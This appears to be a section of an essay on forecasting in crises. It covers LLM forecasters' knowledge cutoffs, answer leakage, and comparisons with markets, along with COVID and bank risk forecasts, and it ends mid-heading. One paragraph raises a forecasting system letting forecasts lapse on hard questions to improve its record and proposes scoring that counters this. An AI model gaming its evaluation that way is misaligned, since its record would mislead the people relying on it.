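A system can issue a new forecast every few hours and still use the same model. A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its knowledge cutoff, and must search for later facts. The best-known evidence that this matters comes from *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024), which introduced a benchmark called Daily Oracle. The benchmark uses language models to write questions from each day's news articles, which also supply the answers. The researchers tested eight models on 31,510 questions about events from January 2020 to December 2024.

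Without news search, average accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 65% at the start of the period to 51% at the end, about the same as guessing. On multiple-choice questions with four options, it fell from 58% to 52%. GPT-4, whose training data ended in April 2023, answered 67% of the multiple-choice questions correctly for 2022 and 52% for 2024.

Dai and colleagues then gave the models up to five relevant articles from before each event. Recent articles usually helped, but accuracy still declined over the period. Most models became less accurate over time even when given the article that contained the answer, although their accuracy was around 90%. The researchers concluded that the models' knowledge of the world and its language had gone out of date, and that search can't fully make up for this.

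A simpler explanation for part of the decline is that models may have remembered the answers to earlier questions, many of which were about events before their cutoffs. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), models told to ignore what they knew had an average Brier score of 0.11 on questions from before their cutoffs, compared with 0.24 on later questions. Human forecasters scored 0.23 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones, so the later questions were hardly more difficult. Each model's score worsened abruptly at its own cutoff, as expected if it had been remembering outcomes. Dai and colleagues also counted refusals as wrong answers, and one model, Mixtral, refused 14–28% of questions when it had no articles.

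Memory explains a drop at the cutoff better than it explains a continued decline afterwards, and newer studies disagree about whether that later decline occurs. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) reports that on FreshBench, an earlier benchmark, newer models were more capable but often declined faster on questions about the future. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) applied Daily Oracle's method to predictions about drug targets, the molecules that new drugs act on. It found no significant trend on its main measure, and a small decline on another that it couldn't attribute to the models. None of these studies establishes how quickly today's best forecasting systems get worse at predicting world events.

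Better search probably helps more than Daily Oracle suggests. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), letting a model run its own searches improved its Brier score from 0.116 to 0.085, without using market prices. But *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that language models' disagreements with prediction markets came more from confident false memories of related facts than from missing knowledge. During a cabinet revolt, a model that wrongly remembers who leads the largest faction could make the same mistake in every new forecast. Giving each forecast an expiry time won't fix that, so the system should also look up the basic facts again before each one.

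### Choosing an expiry time

The cost of age depends on how fast a well-calibrated forecast would be moving. Nobody can predict the direction of its next move, or the forecaster would already have made it. The expected squared changes therefore add up. If a forecast typically moves by *s* a day, leaving it unchanged for *n* days worsens its expected Brier score by about

*n* × *s*²

Suppose the operator will accept a loss of 0.01. If the forecast typically moves by one percentage point a day, it can remain in use for 100 days. If it moves by ten points a day during a revolt, it should expire after one day.

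The operator can't observe these moves in advance, but can use the rate of news reports as a rough guide. For example, the operator could issue a new forecast after every 30 distinct reports, which would be every five days at the normal rate of 6 reports a day and every eight hours at 90 a day. An event like a royal funeral would trigger some unnecessary updates, but these would do little harm. Because a secret coup plot would generate no reports to trigger an update, the rule also needs a maximum age for forecasts, such as a week.

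Forecasting tests often use other schedules. Prophet Arena, a benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), places each new forecast halfway between the previous one and the close of the question. If the first comes 32 days before the close, the next come at 16, 8 and 4 days. The more frequent forecasts near the close capture late information, but if a revolt broke out on the second day, the first forecast would stand for another two weeks.

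Weather forecasters already replace their forecasts on a schedule, and sooner if conditions change. Their airport forecasts usually cover 24 or 30 hours, and they typically issue new ones every six hours. If the weather departs from the forecast by more than a set amount, for example because fog arrives early, they amend it at once. A new forecast cancels the old one, and an office that can't keep a forecast under review is supposed to withdraw it.

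An LLM forecaster could follow the same practice. It might give the prime minister a 60% chance of leaving office within 30 days, "based on reports up to 9 a.m. and valid until 5 p.m. or the next cabinet resignation". If no new forecast has replaced it by then, the system should mark the number as expired and give the reason. It should not delete the number, which is still useful to a reader who has no newer information.

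A forecast's end time also helps people decide whether to wait for the next one. An importer can pay $20,000 to divert a shipment, or risk losing $100,000 if the port closes with the goods inside. At a 25% chance of closure, diverting is the better choice. But suppose a new forecast is due this evening, and it is equally likely to be 45% or 5%. An importer who waits will divert only if it is 45%, for an average cost of $12,500. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay costs less than $7,500 and the ship can still change course when the new forecast arrives.

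Replacing forecasts frequently has its own risks. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news sometimes made language models' forecasts worse, partly because the models fixed on rumours. Forecasts can also change because a model gives different answers on different runs. An operator can check for excessive movement by adding up the squared changes in a forecast, including the last change to the final outcome. For a calibrated forecast that starts at *p*, the sum should be *p*(1 − *p*) on average, or 0.24 for a forecast of 60%. If such forecasts typically move by ten points every hour for two days, the sum is 0.48, twice what it should be. An excess on one question proves little, but the same excess across many questions would show that the system is reacting to noise.

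Like refusal, expiry can make a system's record look better than it should, because the system could let its forecasts lapse whenever a question becomes difficult. In the tournaments that Atanasov and colleagues studied, organisers scored every day a question was open and carried forward each person's last forecast. A contest for expiring forecasts could also score the whole time a question is open, but treat any hours without a valid forecast as refusals and score them at the base rate.

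## How human and statistical forecasts fared in past crises

Widening uncertainty or abstaining makes sense only if forecasts become less reliable in a crisis. The record of past crises should show whether they do, but it is easy to misread because people mostly check old forecasts after something terrible has happened.

Suppose 100 cabinet revolts look equally dangerous at the start, and 20 of them bring down the prime minister. One forecaster gives a 20% chance of departure every time, and an alarmist gives 90%. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, their average Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.65.

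| Forecaster | All 100 revolts | Only the 20 that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 20% | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Always says 90% | 0.65 | 0.01 |

The first forecaster is calibrated and does much better overall. But a newspaper that looks back only at fallen prime ministers will conclude that the alarmist was right. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that if people grade forecasts only after disasters, the best strategy is to predict disaster every time. Failing to warn can also have legal consequences. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter in a trial over the failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

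The same thing happens with forecasts of quantities. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes and three forecasters. The best forecaster knew enough to explain a third of the variation, the second knew only the long-run distribution, and an "extremist" added a large constant to the best forecast. Over all outcomes, the extremist's CRPS was 2.05, against 0.46 for the best forecaster and 0.57 for the uninformed one. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored best, with 0.79 against 0.96 and 1.48 for the other two. When outcomes were easier to predict, the best forecaster scored best even on the extremes. The dilemma is therefore worst where forecasting is hard, as it is in most crises.

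Comparing disasters with non-disasters doesn't solve the problem. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that splitting forecasts by outcome is enough to create a bias. In the example, the forecaster's 20% looks far too low for the 20 revolts that succeeded and too high for the 80 that failed, even though it is calibrated.

### Choosing the cases fairly

The remedy is to choose cases by what people could see at the time. An analyst could take every week of heavy news flow, whether or not the prime minister stayed in office, and compare calibration in those weeks with the rest. Grouping cases by the forecast, as an ordinary calibration check does, also avoids the problem.

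Another option is to keep every case but change the score. Lerch and colleagues discuss a version of the CRPS that adds up errors only at thresholds above some high level. It includes the quiet occasions, so it still penalizes a forecaster who predicts a huge loss that never comes. In their simulation, this put the extremist back in last place, at 0.575. But the best forecaster scored 0.018 and the uninformed one 0.019, so the score barely separated them. In several of their experiments, ordinary scores were better at detecting which of two forecasters was right.

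Even when cases are chosen fairly, bad scores may only mean that events became harder to foresee. Lower accuracy therefore justifies widening or withholding forecasts only if calibration has also worsened.

### Guessing the size of the pandemic

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020 about how bad COVID-19 would get by the end of the year. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists. For each question, people gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

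The United Kingdom recorded 75,346 deaths by the end of the year. The median expert had guessed 30,000 and the median layperson 20,000. The next table shows the percentage of people whose ranges contained the outcome, which should be about 75% for a calibrated group.

| Question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 36% | 10% |
| Infections in the UK | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 42% | 10% |
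| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 57% | 20% |

Being good with numbers helped only a little. In the most numerate quarter of the public, 16% of ranges contained the actual number of deaths. Forecasts were even worse in an earlier German survey that Recchia and colleagues mention. In mid-March 2020, respondents predicted how many Germans would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year, and the actual number passed their median answer 16 days later.

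The researchers chose their questions before anyone knew the answers, so the forecaster's dilemma doesn't arise. Accuracy and calibration were both poor. It is less clear that calibration fell, because nobody asked the same people for ranges in a quiet year, when they might also have been overconfident. Everyone was also forecasting the same pandemic, so a hundred misses are much weaker evidence than a hundred misses from separate crises would be.

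The experts guessed too low on some questions but too high on the worldwide death rate. Their median was 10 deaths per 1,000 infections, about twice the later estimate of 4.55. Shifting all their answers towards a worse pandemic would therefore have made that one less accurate, while wider ranges would have helped on all four questions.

### Weekly forecasts of US deaths

Statistical forecasters left a much longer record. From April 2020, dozens of teams sent weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths to a hub at the University of Massachusetts, which combined them into the ensemble that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) graded 28 models over 79 weeks using the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS for forecasts given as several ranges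 instead of a full distribution.

Each model was compared with a naive baseline, which predicted that the coming weeks would look like the most recent one and set its ranges from past week-to-week changes. The ensemble had 39% less error than this baseline. Its 95% ranges contained 90% of outcomes, and its 50% ranges contained 53%. Most individual models were less reliable. Across these models, the share of outcomes within the 95% ranges varied from 31% to 93%, and only two models came within five points of 95%.

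Over a year and a half of the pandemic, the ensemble was accurate relative to the baseline and only slightly overconfident. That average includes quiet weeks, so Cramer and colleagues looked separately at states where deaths were changing fast. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, the 95% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. In others, such as those in Louisiana and Michigan, the ranges contained it at least 95% of the time but were very wide. The central forecasts were too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling.

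That last pattern is partly to be expected when waves are picked after the event. A calibrated forecaster who is unsure whether deaths will rise will look too low in the places where they did. Cramer and colleagues similarly argue that grading forecasts only at turning points might reward a model that constantly predicts them. Raw errors are also hard to compare, because missing by 10% means many more deaths in a bad week than in a good one. Accuracy clearly fell in the waves. Calibration fell in some of them, including the ten weeks in California that Angelopoulos and colleagues later used to test their method, but not in others.

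### Weekly forecasts of US cases

Case forecasts fared worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez et al., 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead. At state level, only 7 of 22 teams beat the naive baseline. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, fewer than half of the states' case counts fell within the ensemble's 95% ranges, even one week ahead. Similar failures in later waves led the CDC to stop posting case forecasts in December 2021.

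Lopez and colleagues sorted the weeks into four phases by the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Cases rise when it is above 1.

| Phase | Typical error | Most teams' scores against the baseline's average | Coverage of 95% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Too low | Worse | Below 50% at times in three waves |
| Peak | Too low for most teams | Better | Mostly below 95% |
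| Falling | Too high | Worse | Mostly below 95% |
| Trough | Often predicted further falls | Better | Highest of the four phases |

This table also involves some hindsight, because the phase depends on the reproduction number in the week being forecast, which teams couldn't know yet. But hindsight can't explain all of the low coverage. If 95% ranges were calibrated overall, they would miss 5% of the time. Even if every miss happened in the worst weeks, coverage there could fall below 50% only if those weeks accounted for less than a tenth of all forecasts.

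The ranges also weren't calibrated overall. No forecaster's 50% ranges contained more than 36% of outcomes, whether for counties, states or the whole country. These figures cover all the weeks, so they don't depend on a choice of weeks. Case forecasts were least accurate and worst calibrated when cases were changing fast.

The baseline's results are the most useful ones for supporters of widening. It always predicted no change, which is a poor forecast in the middle of a wave, yet it beat most teams when cases were rising or falling. Lopez and colleagues attribute this entirely to its wider ranges. The teams could draw on knowledge of epidemics that the baseline didn't use, but many lost that advantage by making their ranges too narrow.

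One entry, LNQ-ens1, had close to the right coverage in every phase. It combined three machine-learning models, and its team adjusted the weights by hand each week based on recent performance. This is encouraging, but the team stopped forecasting in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves. The teams also described their methods only briefly, so it is unclear which part of LNQ-ens1's method helped.

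Bad data probably doesn't explain the failures. States did report late, revise their figures and sometimes upload weeks of cases in a single day, but the results hardly changed when Lopez and colleagues left out the weeks with revised counts and then the weeks with suspicious spikes.

A better explanation is that case forecasters had no early signal. Deaths follow reported cases by weeks, so death forecasters could use cases that had already been reported, while case forecasters had to guess how a new variant would spread or how people would behave. This suggests that forecasters can remain fairly calibrated in a severe crisis if an observable signal precedes the outcome. Legislators' declared intentions can provide such a signal before a confidence vote, but coups tend to lack one.

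*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises two comparisons of human and model forecasts from the COVID-19 pandemic, one in Germany and Poland and the other in the United Kingdom. It reports that human forecasters tended to beat the models on cases, but the combined human forecasts did worse than the combined models on deaths.

### Banks' loss limits in March 2020

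Every day, banks have to state their value at risk for the next day, which is a loss they should exceed only 1% of the time. This figure works like one end of a forecast range. Regulators count how often the actual loss is larger. A bank with calibrated forecasts should have two or three such breaches in a year of about 250 trading days.

*Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the nine largest and most closely supervised US banks had 57 breaches in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 each. A breach is a day when a bank's trading loss exceeds its 99% value-at-risk estimate, and a calibrated bank would average about 0.6 in a quarter. Most of the breaches came in March. People look at this quarter because markets crashed in it, but 6.3 breaches would be too many even for a whole year.

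To check whether the banks' models were simply bad, Abboud and colleagues at the Federal Reserve ran several standard models on a portfolio of equal parts shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. Some were GARCH models, which raise their estimate of volatility after each large movement. The others used "historical simulation", which calculates the limit from the past year's daily returns.

| Model | Breaches, January to March 2020 |
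|---|---|
| GARCH, new data and new settings every day | 6 |
| GARCH, new data every day, settings from 2019 | 9 |
| Historical simulation | 9 |
| Historical simulation, data a week late | 9 |
| GARCH, data a week late, settings from 2019 | 11 |

The fastest model had a third fewer breaches than historical simulation, but still about ten times as many as it should have. The benefit of reacting quickly also depended on fresh data. With data a week old, the GARCH model did worse than the method that hardly reacts, probably because it was responding to last week's market.

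Abboud and colleagues think even the best model lagged because the market had changed. In the GARCH model, the weight on the previous day's squared surprise rose from 0.29 before the crash to 0.39 by the end of March, so a model fitted to the earlier data would have underreacted. Their explanation is plausible, but both estimates are imprecise, and the difference could be due to chance. The size of the movements is less debatable. The VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility, rose by 24.9 points in a single day that March, whereas during the 2008 financial crisis a rise of 7 points was enough to put a day in the top 1%.

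A loss limit is a stated range, so this was a fall in calibration. Daily losses also became much harder to predict. An average over a long period could have hidden the problem, because earlier research that Abboud and colleagues cite found that banks' limits were too cautious both before and after the 2008 crisis.

Bank regulation has a rule that automatically widens the margin for error when risk forecasts fail, but regulators suspended it during the 2020 market crash. A bank has to hold capital equal to a multiple of its value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose on its trades. The multiple is 3 for a bank with up to four breaches in the past year (days when losses exceeded the estimate) and rises in steps to 4 for a bank with ten or more. In March 2020, higher multiples would have added $3.3 billion to US banks' capital requirements. US regulators first froze the multiples and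 then agreed to ignore every breach between 6 and 27 March. The Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) announced similar temporary relief in the United Kingdom. Regulators in both countries wanted to avoid demanding more capital from banks during a crash, which could have made the crash worse.

The American regulators also suspected that the breaches reflected unusual markets rather than faulty models. That may be a good reason not to punish a bank, but it doesn't help someone relying on the limit. If a limit should be breached on 1% of days but is breached on 10%, it is too low, even if it comes from the best available model.

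### A million forecasts on four platforms

The pandemic and the crash are only two events, however many forecasts people made about them. In 2026, a team led by the psychologist Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University published a much broader test in the journal *PNAS*. According to *Tel Aviv University Study* (Blizovsky, 2026), it covers 1,014,122 forecasts in 12 subject areas over a decade, drawn from Metaculus and three prediction markets (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold).

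Overall, the forecasts were very well calibrated. In *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) writes that events given a *p*% chance happened about *p*% of the time and adds, "Can't beat that." But well-calibrated forecasts can still be improved, because calibration doesn't measure sharpness.

The abstract that Tabarrok quotes also mentions "systematic tendencies toward over- or underestimation in highly consequential areas". Blizovsky specifies that the platforms' probabilities were too high in military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low in elections. The platforms were therefore poorly calibrated in these four areas, two of which are where political crises happen.

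This suggests that good overall calibration doesn't guarantee good calibration on every subject, but it doesn't support widening all forecasts. Suppose conflicts break out in 10% of cases overall, and forecasters overestimate the risk. Moving their forecasts towards 10% helps if they gave 30% to conflicts that break out 20% of the time, but adds to the error if they gave 3% to conflicts that break out 2% of the time. For elections, where the probabilities were already too low, moving a 60% forecast down towards a lower base rate would also add to the error. It is better to recalibrate each subject separately, raising or lowering the probabilities according to its past record.

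The study also sorts forecasts by subject, not by how fast the news was moving, so a question about a border dispute counts as conflict whether the dispute was dormant or tanks were already crossing. An earlier version, *The knowability of the future*, says that calibration "emerges early, when information is scarce". This offers only limited reassurance to people forecasting at the start of a crisis. When little has happened yet, staying near the base rate is usually enough for good calibration, whereas the first days of a coup bring many reports that tempt forecasters away from it.

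### Leadership crises and other surprises

Markets on the fate of a single leader get a lot of attention but are poor tests of calibration. On 21 July 2024, Joe Biden left the US presidential race, 24 days after a debate that led many Democrats to call for his withdrawal. Traders could revise their price thousands of times in between, but there was only one outcome to compare those prices with.

It would take about 100 leadership crises to distinguish a market whose 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time from one whose 60% forecasts come true only half the time. The sample would also have to include the crises in which the leader survived and the story faded. One famous case therefore can't show whether markets did well or badly in leadership crises, and even accuracy is hard to judge without another forecast from the same days to compare.

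The Israeli election of October 2026 shows how quickly people draw conclusions anyway. Israelinfo's *Millions of Dollars in One Night* reports that before voting, Polymarket gave Gadi Eisenkot a 56% chance of becoming prime minister and Benjamin Netanyahu 27.5%. The prices reversed overnight after the first exit polls put Netanyahu ahead. By then, more than $70 million had gone into the main contract. *Twice in Three Days* (Padova, 2026) points out that three days earlier, the same platform had favoured Bolsonaro in Brazil, where Lula won.

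An outcome with a 27.5% chance should happen more than one time in four. Journalists wrote about these two elections because the favourites stumbled, so judging the forecasts by them runs into the forecaster's dilemma again. The sudden reversal wasn't a fault either, since a price should jump when exit polls arrive. A better reason for doubt was available the week before the vote, when *The Researcher Who Checked a Million Bets* (Weissberg, 2026), an interview with Gilead, discussed how emotions distort forecasts about security and why it was unwise to rely on Polymarket ahead of the election.

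In disease scares, traders may instead panic at the first headlines. When hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year at 19%. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reports that the price later fell to 5%, with about $14 million traded.

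A calibrated 19% forecast should end at zero about four times out of five, so the 19% may have been reasonable even though it looks like an overreaction now. Some of the fall would also have come from time passing without a pandemic. To find out whether traders overreact, someone would have to collect every outbreak that set off a similar surge of reports, starting from the day of the surge, and count how many became pandemics.

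## Do language models forecast worse when the news moves fast?

LLM forecasters have records from only a few crises, compared with many for human forecasters and statistical models, because a fair test needs a crisis that began after the model's training data ended. Otherwise the model may have learned the outcome in training. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 met this condition for the models then in use and led to the closest thing yet to a direct test.

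The models did fairly well in that test, but it doesn't show whether they would have done better in a quiet month. Other studies, mostly of ordinary questions, find that language models sometimes react too much to news and sometimes too little.

### Eleven moments in a war

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, from the eve of the first strikes to an Iranian apology to neighbouring countries. They wrote three to five questions for each moment, 42 in all, such as whether Iran would retaliate and whether NATO would join in. They put every question separately to five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-35B. Each prompt contained articles from a dozen outlets, dated before the moment in question, and the models couldn't search for other news.

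Both the stakes and the news flux were high. The researchers' collection held 158 articles from the four weeks before the war, about 6 a day. It grew by about 1,600 in the following week, or more than 200 a day. (These figures include syndicated copies, which the researchers kept because a real system would also find them.)

They scored each forecast as one minus the gap between the probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecast scores 1 and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. The models averaged 0.72. But this score isn't proper, because it doesn't square the gap and so rewards probabilities more extreme than the forecaster believes. Squaring the gaps in the paper's question-by-question results gives the Brier scores below.

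| Theme | Questions | Researchers' score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic effects | 9 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Escalation to other countries | 13 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Leadership and political signals | 7 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| All questions | 42 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Always answering 50% | | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Overall, the models clearly did better than always answering 50%. Li and colleagues conclude that the models are most reliable on economic effects, but by the Brier score they did about as well on the outbreak of the war. They did worse on escalation and leadership by both the Brier score and the researchers' measure. They did worst on 3 March, when nine countries were involved and Israel had sent ground forces into Lebanon. They scored 0.55 on the researchers' measure that day, and their Brier score of 0.27 was slightly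 worse than always answering 50%.

A stronger baseline than a constant 50% is a forecaster who knows in advance what share of the events will happen and gives that share as the probability every time. This forecaster would match the models' score of 0.13 only if about 85% of the questions had the same answer. The paper doesn't list the outcomes, but that seems unlikely, since the questions include events that happened, such as Iranian retaliation, and several that didn't, such as NATO's entry into the war.

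On 27 February, the five models put the probability of American strikes on Iran at 75% to 90%, and the strikes began the next day. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini also gave probabilities of 60% and 65% that the United States would put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, but they are hard to reconcile. The articles described both a huge military build-up and progress in talks in Geneva, and the two models seem to have given more weight to whichever the question mentioned.

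The models' largest shared error was on whether Iran would abandon its nuclear non-proliferation commitments. They put the probability between 66% and 95%, but Iran had not done so by the study's mid-March cutoff. This question and four others account for nearly half of the total Brier penalty, so the averages depend heavily on a few questions.

Scores also got worse during the week, with the average Brier score rising from 0.09 over the first six moments to 0.19 over the last five. The models may have struggled as news piled up, but the subject may also explain the difference, since most of the later questions were about escalation and leadership.

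### How long the fighting would last

At each time point, the researchers also asked the models how and when the conflict might wind down, and summarised the answers by hand. In some answers, winding down meant an informal pause, while in others it meant a ceasefire or a first agreement.

| Model | Estimate on 27–28 February | Estimate on 6 March |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1–4 weeks | 2–4 weeks |
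| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 2–4 weeks | 4–8 weeks |
| Qwen and Kimi | 2–6 weeks | 4–8 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–8 weeks | 6–12 weeks |

The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire on 8 April, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026). That was five and a half weeks after the war began and just under five weeks after 6 March. Both of GPT-5.4's estimates were too short. Gemini's first estimate was also too short, but its revised, longer one included the right date. Claude's first range included the date, but its revised range started too late.

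The ceasefire didn't end the conflict. ABC News' *Is an Iran deal ‘over’ and war back on?* (2026) reported new strikes by both sides in early July, and in late August Xinhua described the negotiations as stalled. By December the conflict was in its tenth month. On 6 March, Gemini had predicted that hostilities would end within three to six months, while GPT-5.4, Qwen and Kimi had predicted a long "frozen conflict" after the first pause. The models were better at predicting when the first pause would come than at predicting that it wouldn't hold, although the pause was also easier to forecast.

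### Why one war can't settle it

The study has no calm period to compare with. The models' Brier score of 0.13 is better than the 0.184 that GPT-5 achieved in Prophet Arena, where most questions were about sports, but this doesn't show that language models forecast wars better than sports, because some of the war questions were easy. For example, after the United States began evacuating its citizens from the region, the researchers asked whether other countries would do the same.

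Other questions were hard to grade. Most had no deadline, and some asked only whether something "could" happen. Li and colleagues counted an event as not happening if it hadn't occurred by the time of writing, at least a week later. But if a model's 60% forecast that American ground troops will enter Iran covers the whole war, two weeks without an invasion is little evidence of whether the forecast was good. They acknowledge this problem and present the scores as support for a case study, not as a benchmark.

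The researchers also chose the moments in hindsight, partly by asking five people in the Middle East which ones they remembered most vividly. People remember days when something dramatic happened, so this probably favours models that tend to predict escalation. All 42 questions are about the same war, and all five models read the same articles, so the 210 forecasts provide far less evidence than 210 independent ones would.

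### When the answer leaks into the test

Any test that asks a model to forecast from an earlier date has to keep out information from after that date. This information can leak in through the model's memory, which explains why models look much better on events from before their knowledge cutoffs. It can also leak in through searches for old news.

The war study probably had such a leak. Its appendix reproduces Claude's answer to a question dated 28 February about whether Iran would retaliate for the first strikes. Claude gave a probability of 95%, partly on the grounds that Iran had already fired missiles at American bases in five countries. The answer also included the fact that Mojtaba Khamenei had succeeded his father as supreme leader, which happened on 3 March according to the researchers' timeline. The answers from GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen describe retaliation as a future event, so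 the leak didn't affect every forecast equally.

News sites often update a page without changing its original date, which may be how the later facts got in. In other cases, the search tool returns articles published after the date limit. This happened in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, which tested the effect of adding news to a prompt. A few of those articles effectively gave the answer. The researchers removed the late articles they found.

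Leaks make forecasts look better than they are, and they are probably most common in a crisis, when editors rewrite the same page many times a day. A test based on archived news could therefore miss a drop in accuracy during crises. The safest remedy is to record forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, as Prophet Arena and Metaculus do.

### Comparing models with market prices

Forecasts made in uncertain conditions can also be judged against a market price from the same moment. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) did this for 150 yes-or-no markets on Kalshi that ran between October 2025 and January 2026. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, forecast each market without seeing its price. They did so at five points in the market's life, once with web search and once without, for a total of 15,000 forecasts.

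The researchers report a skill score:

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ market's Brier score)

A skill of +0.30 means 30% less error than the market, and −0.69 means 69% more. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, forecast better than the market when the price was near 50% and worse when it was near 0% or 100%.

| Market price | Claude's skill | Models that beat the market |
|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | +0.30 | 7 of 10 |
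| 30–40% or 60–70% | +0.07 | 2 of 10 |
| 10–30% or 70–90% | −0.19 | 0 of 10 |
| Below 10% or above 90% | −0.69 | 0 of 10 |

Because skill is a ratio, it exaggerates small differences when the market is nearly certain. If the market's Brier score on these questions is 0.03, a skill of −0.69 means that Claude scored about 0.05, only 0.02 worse. On toss-ups, where the market's score is about 0.25, a skill of +0.30 means an improvement of 0.075.

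The toss-up result is the most relevant one here, because a crisis can quickly turn a near-certainty into an open question. It favors LLM forecasters, but Lee and colleagues didn't measure news flux, so a toss-up could be an evenly matched game in a quiet week. Half the markets had less than about $35,000 in trading, and prices based on so little trading may be easy to beat. The researchers also give no margins of error, and the toss-up group contains only 129 price readings, some from the same market.

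All ten models did worse than the market on politics, and web search made seven of them worse still. GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market without search, with a skill of −0.005, but its skill fell to −0.48 with search. Search helped all ten models on sports and economic data. The researchers suggest that the information that matters in politics may be hard to find on the public web. There were also only 30 political markets, so a few bad forecasts could have had a large effect.

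### The last hours before a result

In TimeSeek, Claude's skill was +0.17 just after a market opened, −0.14 halfway through, and −0.83 just before the close. All ten models did far worse than the market by the end. These results could easily be mistaken for evidence that models fail when news comes quickly.

But skill can fall while a model's forecasts improve. Here is an invented example.

| | Market's Brier score | Model's Brier score | Model's skill |
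|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after opening | 0.20 | 0.17 | +0.15 |
| Just before the close | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.80 |

The model's error has almost halved, but the market's has fallen by three-quarters. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports a similar pattern in Prophet Arena, which covered 1,367 events and 23 models. The models' Brier scores generally improved as the result approached, but the market's improved faster. Several leading models had been ahead of the market when the result was still far off.

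Forecasts made shortly before an outcome depend heavily on the latest information. Traders can respond to an announcement within seconds, while these models made forecasts only at scheduled times, so Prophet Arena left the final three hours out of its main comparison. That is sensible for a test of reasoning, but someone following a party revolt may care about exactly those hours. More frequent forecasts should close part of the gap between the models and traders, if the system uses new reports well.

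### Reacting too much

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* provides evidence that models sometimes use new reports badly. The researchers asked four models 150 questions from the first seven months of 2025, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets from before the question's creation date. If news reliably helped, the models should have given more correct yes-or-no answers with the snippets.

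| Model | All 150 questions, without news | With news | 50 political and geopolitical questions, without news | With news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94 | 99 | 37 | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95 | 92 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 88 | 37 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 | 94 | 40 | 36 |

Only GPT-5 got more answers right with news. Its average Brier score also improved, from 0.23 to 0.21, while Claude's worsened from 0.24 to 0.25. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

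The Brier scores in this study also need care, and the number of correct answers is a safer guide. Without news, GPT-4.1 put 22 of the 25 geopolitical questions on the right side of 50%, yet its reported Brier score on them was 0.40. That is impossible, because the worst score a model can get with 22 right answers is 0.34. Some models probably gave their confidence in a "no" where the formula requires the probability of a "yes".

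News can mislead a model, as two examples show. One question asked whether US tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, a model answered no with 85% confidence. After reading headlines that tariffs were "likely" to rise to that level, it answered yes with 65% confidence, but no such tariff was in force by the deadline. Another question asked whether the S&P 500, an index of American shares, would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Stories about record highs raised the forecast probability from 34% to 54%, but the index stayed below 6,050.

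The researchers chose these examples because the news turned a right answer into a wrong one. News must also have turned some wrong answers into right ones, or GPT-5 couldn't have improved. The examples therefore show that overreaction to rumours and recent trends happens, but not how common it is.

In a similar case from the Iran war, Li and colleagues asked whether the United Kingdom would become directly involved. Gemini gave 65%, citing opposition politicians who were demanding it. Their demands got a lot of news coverage, but they weren't in government. Claude gave 18%, noting that Britain had stayed out of the first strikes and had no warships in the Gulf.

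### Reacting too little

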